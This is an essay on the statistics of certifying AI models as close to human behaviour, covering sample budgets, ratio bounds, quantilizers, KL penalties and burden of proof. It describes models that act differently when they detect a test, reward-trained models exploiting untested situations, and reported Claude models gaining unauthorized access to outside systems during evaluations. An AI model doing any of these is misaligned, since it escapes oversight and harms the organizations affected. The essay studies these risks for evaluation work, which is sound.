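A model can match the human average on every question and still combine answers in ways that people don't. Suppose half the population answers "yes" to both of two questions and the other half answers "no" to both. A model that tosses a coin for each question matches both averages, so comparing one question at a time would show no difference. But half of the model's simulated respondents answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, which no person does, and the TV distance between the human and model distributions of answer pairs is 0.5.

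Equal failure rates can also hide different kinds of failure. Gao and colleagues compared two versions of a Llama model that each solved fewer than 10% of a set of coding problems. One wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Similarly, a model and a group of help-desk workers might each mishandle 5% of calls, the workers by refusing legitimate requests and the model by giving passwords to strangers.

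A judge can react only to what comes up in the conversation, and five minutes of small talk is unlikely to include a request to reset a password. Rare behaviour is hard to detect even when it does come up. If a model imitated people perfectly except in 1% of conversations, where it did something so strange that every judge identified it as the model, judges would still choose it as the human 49.5% of the time. Detecting that drop from 50% with 80% probability would take about 62,000 games. In the roughly 250 games that Jones and Bergen ran with GPT-4.5 playing a persona, such behaviour would have appeared two or three times.

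## How many samples a safety certificate would need

If the total variation distance between a model and people is at most ε, an act that people commit with probability h has probability at most h + ε with the model. When the act is rare, ε can be much larger than h. Suppose a help desk takes a million calls a year, and its employees give a password to a stranger in one call out of a million. A model that does so 100,001 times a year could still be certified with ε = 0.1. To allow only one extra leak a year, ε would have to be one in a million.

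Certifying that a model is within distance 0.1 of people doesn't rule out password leaks, which are the kind of behavior an evaluator wants a certificate to exclude. A model at that distance may leak no passwords, since most of the distance may come from harmless differences in wording.

The severity of the worst outcome matters too. If the worst possible call costs B, the expected cost per call with the model is at most the expected cost with people plus ε·B. If B is 10 million dollars, ε = 0.1 allows the expected cost to rise by up to 1 million dollars per call.

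Some researchers think that rare behaviour accounts for much of the danger from AI. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current systems do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but thinks that misbehaviour on the rest could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagrees in the same discussion and attributes most of the risk to systems that consistently pursue unintended goals. If RohanS is right, ε has to be smaller than the tiny share of inputs on which a model misbehaves.

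### Limiting the ratio of probabilities

Another kind of guarantee limits how many times more likely the model is than people to do something. Let p(S) be the probability of an event S with people and q(S) its probability with the model. A ratio bound requires

q(S) ≤ c·p(S) for every event S.

The model's expected harm is then at most c times that of people, however bad the worst outcome is, and the model never does anything that people never do.

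A ratio bound can hold for a model that is far from people in total variation distance. For example, a model that gives only half of the answers people give, each twice as often, satisfies the bound with c = 2 at a distance of 0.5. Another model might behave exactly like people except that in one conversation out of a thousand it causes a disaster that people would never cause. Its distance from people is only 0.001, but it satisfies no ratio bound.

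Taylor (2016) used a ratio bound in *Quantilizers* to design a safer kind of decision-maker, called a quantilizer, that doesn't simply maximize its goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with maximizing through a system told to make money on the stock market. If its goal doesn't mention market crashes, the system may cause one by accident while making as much money as it can.

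1. Start from the distribution of plans that people would come up with.
2. Rank the plans by how well they serve the stated goal.
3. Keep the best-ranked plans that together have probability s, such as the top 1%.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how likely people are to choose it.

The last step divides each remaining plan's probability by s, so no plan becomes more than 1/s times as likely as it was with people. If one human plan in 10,000 would crash the market, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% crashes it with probability at most 1 in 100. The probability reaches that limit if all the dangerous plans rank in the top 1%, which is plausible if reckless plans make more money. A smaller s improves performance on the stated goal but weakens the protection. Picking from the top 1% is roughly like collecting 100 human plans and carrying out the best one.

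The guarantee is relative to the distribution in step 1. If a learned imitator supplies the plans instead of people, the evaluator also needs a bound on the ratio between the imitator's distribution and people's, and the two factors multiply.

Samples can't establish a ratio bound for every event. Suppose an event has probability one in a billion under the human distribution and one in 10 million under the model's. The model then violates any bound with c below 100, but 100,000 of its answers have only a 1% chance of including the event. A ratio bound over all events therefore has to come from how the system works. Cohen and Hutter's imitator, described at the start, is an attempt to build in such a bound. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the demonstrator.

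### Many steps and many calls

Small differences at each step add up over a long interaction, so a limit of 0.001 per step allows a distance of up to 0.1 over 100 steps. The harm can grow faster than the distance if one unusual act leads the model into situations where it no longer behaves like people. The chance that this has happened by step t is at most 0.001·t. If every later step then goes wrong, about 5 of the 100 steps could go wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if each unusual act affected only its own step. In general, the expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of the interaction's length.

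Bounds on the ratio of a model's probabilities to people's multiply over the steps of a sequence. A model that is at most 1% more likely than people to take any given next step can be 145 times as likely as people to produce a given sequence of 500 steps. Similarly, a quantilizer that picks from the top half of human actions at each of 20 steps can make a sequence about a million times as likely. If it instead picked once from the top half of complete 20-step plans, it would make any plan at most twice as likely.

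An evaluator therefore has to decide whether ε refers to a step, a conversation or a year of operation. If a model has an extra one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster in each conversation, the chance of at least one extra disaster over 10,000 independent conversations is about 63%.

### Staying close to a learned human model

Developers often train a language model first to predict human text and then, through reinforcement learning, to earn a high score. To keep the second stage from producing strange behaviour, they penalize the KL divergence from the adjusted model to the original one. If the original model matched human behaviour exactly, this penalty would protect well against acts that people almost never commit, because the divergence depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the protection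 can fail when the original is only a learned approximation of people.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never reset a password without a check, but an imitator does so 5% of the time and otherwise matches them. The divergence from people to the imitator, which training on human data keeps small, is 0.05. If the adjusted model copies the imitator exactly, the divergence from the adjusted model to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the adjusted model to people is infinite.

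Cohen and colleagues' main argument is about situations that have never occurred. They imagine an ideal learner that considers every computable theory of how the demonstrator behaves and gives shorter theories more weight.

1. Take the true theory of the demonstrator, and add a clause: "after some event that has never happened, do whatever earns the highest score".
2. The altered theory has made exactly the same predictions as the true one so far, so no amount of past data counts against it.
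3. If the clause takes D bits to write down, the altered theory keeps at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the original.
4. When the event happens, a score-maximizing model can follow the clause. Its total divergence from the imitator for the rest of its life is at most D bits.

Suppose the clause takes 100 bits. A developer who allows a divergence of 0.001 bits per token has allowed 100 bits after 100,000 tokens, which is enough for the model to follow the clause. The demonstrators' good behaviour doesn't help, since they have never been in the new situation. More training data helps very little. It makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

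Real neural networks are not ideal learners of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that the language model Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that a model they trained with reinforcement learning exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the mechanism but is far from showing that current models would follow such a clause.

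Cohen and colleagues also argue that limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence, even with a perfect imitator. A model allowed a distance of 0.1 over its lifetime can behave exactly like people with probability 0.9 and follow its highest-scoring plan with probability 0.1, even if people would never follow that plan. In that case the model's KL divergence from people would be infinite, so any finite limit on KL divergence would at least rule this out.

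How much reassurance an additive bound provides depends on how the model was trained. A plain imitator's errors come from imperfect learning and have no particular tendency to be harmful, but training a model to maximize a score may produce harmful behavior that takes up the entire allowed distance. A certificate for the imitator also doesn't carry over to a system that a developer later trains from it, so the evaluator has to test the final system.

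### Sample budgets

The table compares the certificates discussed so far. It assumes that a person takes ten minutes to write an answer and works 2,000 hours a year. All the figures omit constant factors except the one for a named harm, which is for 95% confidence.

| What the certificate establishes | Human answers | Model answers | Human writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 categories: distance below 0.05 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2 months |
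| 20 categories: accept at 0.025, reject at 0.05 | 2,500–3,800 | 2,500–3,800 | 2–4 months |
| A million outcomes: distance below 0.1, model's probabilities known | 100,000 | None | 8 years |
| A million outcomes: distance below 0.1, both sides sampled | 215,000 | 215,000 | 18 years |
| A million outcomes: accept at 0.05, reject at 0.1, model's probabilities known | 1.9–25 million | None | 160–2,100 years |
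| Full texts, each with probability at most 2^(−100) | At least 10^15 | None | At least 80 billion years |
| A named harm: rate below 1 in 10,000 | None | 30,000 | None |

The ranges come from the lower and upper bounds of Canonne and colleagues, and the figure for full texts comes from the lower bound of Hangleiter and colleagues.

Eighteen person-years of work is realistic for a large company. A thousand people could write 215,000 answers by working about 36 hours each. By the formula of Diakonikolas and colleagues, a 1% error rate would require 30 person-years, which is still feasible.

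But this guarantee is weak, because ε = 0.1 allows a harmful act in one answer out of ten. A smaller ε costs much more. The figures below are for a million outcomes, with both distributions sampled.

| ε | Human answers | Writing time in person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 215,000 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 830 |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 83,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 billion | 8.3 million |

Coarse categories don't solve this problem. With 20 categories and ε = 0.0001, the formula still requires 450 million human answers, or about 37,000 person-years.

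Tolerance requires few extra samples when there are few categories. With 20 categories, accepting a model at half the maximum distance roughly doubles the number of samples needed, compared with at least a 19-fold increase for a million. A developer with a good but imperfect model therefore has a much better chance of getting a coarse certificate. But the theorems describe large numbers of categories, so their constants matter more with only 20. By the earlier Hoeffding calculation, 54,000 human answers are enough to estimate all 20 frequencies and distinguish a distance of 0.025 from 0.05 with a 5% error rate, if the model's probabilities are known. That is 4.5 person-years of work, though the best test probably needs fewer answers.

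### Ruling out a named harm

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model leaks passwords in fewer than one conversation out of 10,000. If the true rate is p or higher, the chance of seeing no leak in m independent conversations is at most (1 − p)^m, which is less than e^(−pm). The latter bound falls to 5% when pm = ln 20, or about 3. So 3/p conversations without a leak show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below p. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 conversations.

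Statisticians call this the rule of three. It doesn't depend on the number of possible texts, and the evaluator needs no human answers for comparison. If a grader can check a conversation in one minute, 30,000 conversations take 500 hours.

One leak is enough to fail this test, so a model has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. A model whose leak rate is a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time, and one at a third of the limit passes 37% of the time. The evaluator can allow a few leaks by using a larger sample. With 92,000 conversations, three times as many as before, and at most four leaks allowed, the model at a third of the limit passes 80% of the time, and the error rate stays at 5%.

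An evaluator can use the same conversations to test for many named harms. To test for 1,000 harms with a total error probability of 5%, the evaluator allows each test an error probability of 0.005%, which raises the factor of 3 to ln 20,000, or about 10. The evaluator then needs 99,000 conversations in which none of the harms occur, although graders have to check each conversation for all 1,000.

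An evaluator may instead want to compare the model with people on one harm. Suppose the model and people each leak a password once in 1,000 conversations, and the evaluator wants to show that the model's rate exceeds people's by less than one in 1,000. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, this takes about 12,400 conversations from each side. At ten minutes each, the human conversations take about one person-year. If both the leak rate and the margin are one in a million, they take a thousand times as long.

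The rule of three also assumes that the grader notices every harmful reply. If the grader catches a random 90% of them, 33,000 conversations are enough. But more conversations can't make up for a grader that always misses one kind of leak.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how many transcripts a company can search for a named harm and how hard it is to interpret the result. Some of Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and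 the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

If these were independent trials and the search missed nothing, four incidents in 481 million would let us be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 52 million. But all four incidents happened in evaluations built by a single partner, where Claude was told it was in a simulation but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The incident was unlikely in most of the 481 million transcripts. In the first scan, which concentrated on transcripts with possible internet access, the rate was three in 141,000, about 2,500 times the rate in the larger search.

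### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some aircraft software is required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing could not justify such claims, and that adding other available evidence, such as the quality of the development process, would not be enough. They also calculated that someone who knows only that a program has run for a thousand hours without failing should give it only even odds of running another thousand without failing.

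Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. On American roads, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

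Language models are easier to test in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so 30 million test conversations, enough for a limit of one in 10 million, may be affordable. It is harder to grade the conversations accurately and make them resemble real use. Testing in parallel also doesn't reproduce slow processes, so running a thousand copies for a day each provides little evidence about what one copy does after a thousand days.

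Later work on reliability combines testing with other kinds of evidence. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex system backed up by one simple enough that it may have no faults. It shows that the chance of both failing is at most the complex system's failure rate times the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Suppose a model tries to reset a password improperly once in 1,000 calls, and a small program blocks any reset without an identity check. If there is a 1% chance that the program has a fault, the chance of an improper reset is at most one in 100,000 per call.

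Testing the model to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 calls, while testing it to one in 1,000 takes 3,000. The saving in calls depends on the 1% chance of a fault, which is a judgement about one particular program. If that program does have a fault, the true risk may be one in 1,000 on every call. The method also works only for harms that a simple program can recognize.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's internal workings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would track the structures that a model acquires during training and use them to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, even if it has never appeared in a sample. They would then train the model to lower that estimate. This method would avoid the 3/p limit, which applies only to evidence from observed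 behaviour. Winer presents the plan as a hope and says that several parts are still missing, so no evaluator can yet base a certificate on it.

### Is closeness the right thing to certify?

Given how many samples these tests need, one could object that if the aim is to prevent leaks, lies and disasters, we should test for those directly instead of comparing the model with people. A test of closeness to people fails a model that is more careful than they are, such as one that never resets a password without a check, or one that merely uses different words. It also passes a model that reproduces human dishonesty and carelessness. And at any ε for which we can practically collect enough samples, it allows rare disasters that people would never cause.

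The usual reply is that a list of harms covers only the harms people thought of. A new kind of system may cause a new kind of harm, while a certificate of closeness covers every event, named or not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how an argument built on named threats depends on the list. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Without a claim like this, we could conclude little about overall risk from evidence against each listed threat.

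A closeness test can catch common harms that nobody thought to look for. If a model does something harmful in 15% of conversations and people never do it, a test with ε = 0.1 will probably reject the model. But the same test can accept a model that does it in 5% of conversations. To catch an unforeseen harm that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, a closeness test over a million possible outcomes needs on the order of a billion human answers. The certificate's coverage of unforeseen harms therefore has little practical value for the rare disasters that worry people most.

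An evaluator can also look for unforeseen harms without testing closeness. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and flag anything a reasonable person would find alarming. If they flag nothing, the rate of harm that such reviewers recognize is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The evaluator has to choose the reviewers in advance but doesn't have to list the harms. The review would still miss harm that isn't visible in the conversation, such as a subtle flaw in computer code or advice that turns out badly a year later. A comparison of full texts could in principle reveal such differences, but it would need too many answers to be feasible.

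Closeness is still worth testing because the safety argument for imitators relies on people's behaviour being acceptable as a whole, including behaviour that nobody has analysed. That argument doesn't apply to an imitator that has drifted away from human behaviour, even if it passes every test for named harms. A coarse certificate, such as one for 20 categories, can detect large drift with a few thousand answers. It can't replace tests for rare harms, which need a smaller ε than is practical for any closeness test.

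### When situations change

All these guarantees hold only if the test situations come from the same distribution as the ones the model will meet in use. Suppose a model leaks passwords only when a caller threatens legal action, and such threats occur in one of every 100,000 test calls. The model has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 test calls without a leak. The conclusion that it leaks less than once in 10,000 calls would then be true for calls from the test distribution. But if threats later become a hundred times as common, the model will leak once in 1,000 calls, and fraudsters who discover that threats work can make it leak whenever they like.

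An evaluator can allow for a shift in the mix of situations if they know how large it can be. If no kind of situation becomes more than w times as common, the rate of harm grows at most w-fold. Halving the rate of leaks in each situation would then offset a doubling of the risky situations. If the evaluator knows only that the total variation distance between the old and new mixes is at most τ, the rate can rise by up to τ, which is too much for rare harms unless τ is tiny. Neither limit helps with situations that never occurred in testing, which are where Cohen and colleagues expect an imitator to be unreliable.

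If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, its test answers don't come from the distribution that the certificate is about, and collecting more of them won't help. In its report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. It also warns that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats awareness of evaluations as a question about whether results carry over to real use, and supplements fixed tests with simulated deployment, monitoring and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

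Sampling real conversations avoids the difference between testing and use, but it detects harm only after it has happened. It works best for harms that are small enough to tolerate a few times. An evaluator could certify a model for a limited release, then use the conversations from that release to justify a larger one. But a clean record supports only a modest extension. If a model has handled a million conversations without a disaster, and we know nothing else about it, then by Littlewood and Strigini's calculation it has an even chance of a disaster in the next million.

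The system around a model can also change without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. A test that included a working classifier wouldn't have covered the system people used during those months.

People change as well, so the human answers behind a certificate can go out of date. An evaluator could test whether the distribution of human answers has stayed the same over 12 months. For a million outcomes and an average distance of 0.1, the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues on collections of distributions gives, ignoring constant factors, a total of about 490,000 human answers, or 41 person-years.

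Checking an update to the model takes much less data if the evaluator can read both versions' probabilities. The method described earlier can estimate the distance between two versions to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, from about 4,600 texts and no new human answers. The distances between successive versions add up, so after enough updates the evaluator has to collect human answers again. Like all additive bounds, the comparison is also poor at detecting rare failures, because an update that adds a disaster in one conversation out of 1,000 barely changes the distance.

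### Who has to prove safety

When there is too little evidence to decide whether a model is safe, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. There are good reasons to put it on the developer, who controls the model, has most of the data and profits from a release. The people who could be harmed usually lack the data and access to prove that a model is dangerous.

A judgement that risk is low can differ from proof that it is. In October 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, relying mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far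 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

In distribution-testing terms, that last doubt is about soundness. A procedure offers little assurance if it returns "low" when the risk is low but might also return "low" when the risk is high. And the support that METR found most convincing will weaken as models become more capable.

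Missing data can be mistaken for evidence of safety, as happened in an earlier case. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also criticized the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

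Whether a company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds can also depend on who has the burden of proof. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold. That judgment is enough to trigger precautions if they begin when the developer can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, but not if they begin only when someone proves that a model has crossed it.

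These reviews contain no counterpart to ε or δ. A rating such as "low" has no agreed margin, and a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" has no error rate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. On this view, outside investigators should first publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can judge it and the field can develop shared standards before formal auditing begins. This is a serious objection to asking for statistical certificates of overall safety now. It applies less to narrow claims, such as a limit on a named harm in a specified setting, which an auditor can already check with a stated margin and error rate.

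Publishing the evidence can help a developer's competitors. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence they can't see. This is better than having to trust the developer's judgement, but readers still can't repeat the analysis.

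A burden of proof constrains a developer only if failing to meet it has consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without some commitment of this kind, a developer can proceed after an inconclusive result just as it could after a favourable one.

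However, a requirement that nobody can meet is effectively a ban. Proving that a model's full-length answers are within 0.1 of people's would take at least 10^15 samples, so a regulator who demanded that proof would block a perfect imitator along with every dangerous model. That may be the right decision for some systems, but the regulator should make it openly. Developers can meet a requirement to show that a named harm occurs in fewer than one conversation out of 10,000. This takes 30,000 model answers and careful grading, so the number of samples is no excuse for failing to do it.
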